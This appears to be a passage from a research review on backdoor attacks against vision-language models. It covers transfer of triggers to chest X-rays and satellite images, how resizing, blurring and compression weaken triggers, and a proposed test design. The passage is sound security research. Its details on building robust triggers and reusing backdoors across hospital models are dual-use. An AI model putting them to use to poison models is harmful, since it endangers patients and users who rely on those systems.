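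Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *BAPLe++*, moved backdoors between models but used the same kind of X-ray throughout. They trained prompt vectors and a trigger on one model, then used them on another without further training. Transfer from MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP lowered the attack's success rate by less than 10 percentage points, compared with an attack trained directly on BioMedCLIP. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker, possibly because BioMedCLIP is easier to attack, as the BadNets results suggest. An attacker could evidently reuse a backdoor at a hospital with a different model.

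Khan and colleagues also measured how image processing affects the trigger. Across the twelve combinations of model and collection, BAPLe succeeded on average in 96% of cases on unprocessed pictures, 72% after blurring and 66% after strong JPEG compression. The effect varied widely. On one set of X-rays, blurring reduced success from 100% to 91% on BioMedCLIP but from 99.6% to 60% on MedCLIP. Scanners and hospital software that process images differently might therefore weaken a trigger even when the body part and type of scan are the same.

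*BadToken* (2025) is closer to instruction tuning because it targets a model that writes diagnoses. The trigger is the letter "L" that radiographers often use to mark the left side of a chest X-ray. After training on 2,000 X-rays, the model added the attacker's text to its output for 49 of 50 test X-rays with the mark and one of 50 clean ones. Ordinary X-rays can carry the same mark, so the backdoor might also activate by accident, but the test set is too small to show how often.

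An earlier study, *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models* (2024), also tested only chest X-rays, using white and black patches and a frequency trigger. No published study appears to have trained an image backdoor on one type of medical image and tested it on another, or to have transferred one from photographs to medical images.

### Satellite images

Research on backdoors in satellite-image models began with classifiers rather than VLMs. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes an early attack on a network that classified land use from overhead images. *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022) extended the idea to models that label every part of an image, hiding the trigger by mixing in selected frequencies from another image. Both attacks are limited to overhead imagery.

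There seems to be no published backdoor test on a VLM built for satellite images. The EuroSAT result from Bai and colleagues is therefore the most relevant cross-domain evidence, but that test used a CLIP classifier and an optimized trigger.

### How the pictures could affect a trigger

The physical differences between domains suggest several ways a trigger could fail. These are conjectures, since none of the studies above isolates them in a backdoored VLM.

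Standard greyscale conversion turns the yellow of MABA's ovals, (255, 216, 0), into a light grey of about 203, similar to bone on an X-ray. Random colour noise keeps about two thirds of its contrast, because the three colour channels partly cancel out. If the attacker adds yellow ovals after the conversion and the software keeps the colour, the ovals will stand out more on an X-ray than on most photographs.

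Resizing can be more damaging to the trigger. Suppose an attacker puts a 16-pixel noise square on an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, and the software shrinks the image to 224 pixels. The square is then less than two pixels wide, and averaging about 80 original pixels into each new one removes almost 90% of the noise's contrast. Experiments that add the trigger after resizing avoid this problem, but a real attacker may not be able to add it at that stage.

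Satellite images have no fixed "up" direction, so a trigger on the ground could appear at any angle. It would also need to be very large. At 10 metres per pixel, the resolution of the satellite data behind EuroSAT, a 16-pixel square would be 160 metres wide. Digital triggers don't have this limit, which is one reason the EuroSAT result is weak evidence about physical triggers.

Flat colour in drawings could make a trigger more or less effective. A patch should be easier for the model to detect on blank paper, where there is little else in the image. But white pixels can't get any brighter, so clipping removes roughly half of any noise added to a white background. This might explain why BadCLIP's lowest success rate in the table was on sketches, although the gap is only 0.3 percentage points, which is too small to need much explanation.

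For a physical object, distance and light also matter. If an object of width $W$ is at distance $Z$ from a camera with a focal length of $F$ pixels, its width in the picture is about

$$w=\frac{FW}{Z}$$

With a focal length of $F=1{,}000$ pixels, a 30-centimetre balloon is 30 pixels wide at 10 metres and 7.5 pixels wide at 40 metres. Shrinking the frame from 1,600 to 336 pixels wide reduces these widths to about 6 and 1.6 pixels. The balloon may also look brown or grey at dusk, whereas a digital patch keeps its colour.

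### A test on X-rays

An experiment on photographs and chest X-rays could supply the missing medical result. A VLM would train on equal numbers of each, with ordinary captions for the photographs and short reports for the X-rays. The researchers would put the trigger and a banana caption on 5% of the photographs and leave every X-ray clean. They would then test the model on three sets of pictures:

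- photographs with the trigger, to check that the model learned the backdoor
- X-rays with the trigger, to see whether it carries over
- X-rays without the trigger, to count false alarms

The banana caption is useful here because a normal X-ray report would almost never mention a banana. A hospital would probably tune its model on its own clean scans, so it matters whether clean X-rays protect against the trigger. Training another model without any X-rays would test this. Poisoning the X-rays instead of the photographs would test whether the trigger transfers from X-rays to photographs.

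BadNets, Blended and the single yellow oval would be good triggers to test first, since they performed so differently after training on restyled data. Adding each trigger before resizing the X-ray in one test and after resizing it in another would separate the effect of resizing from that of the new domain. Each version would need several training runs because DualKey's results varied so much.

The same design would work with satellite images or drawings instead of the X-rays. For physical triggers, researchers could photograph the same street with and without a balloon, at several distances and times of day. Comparing each pair would show whether the balloon itself changes the model's answer.
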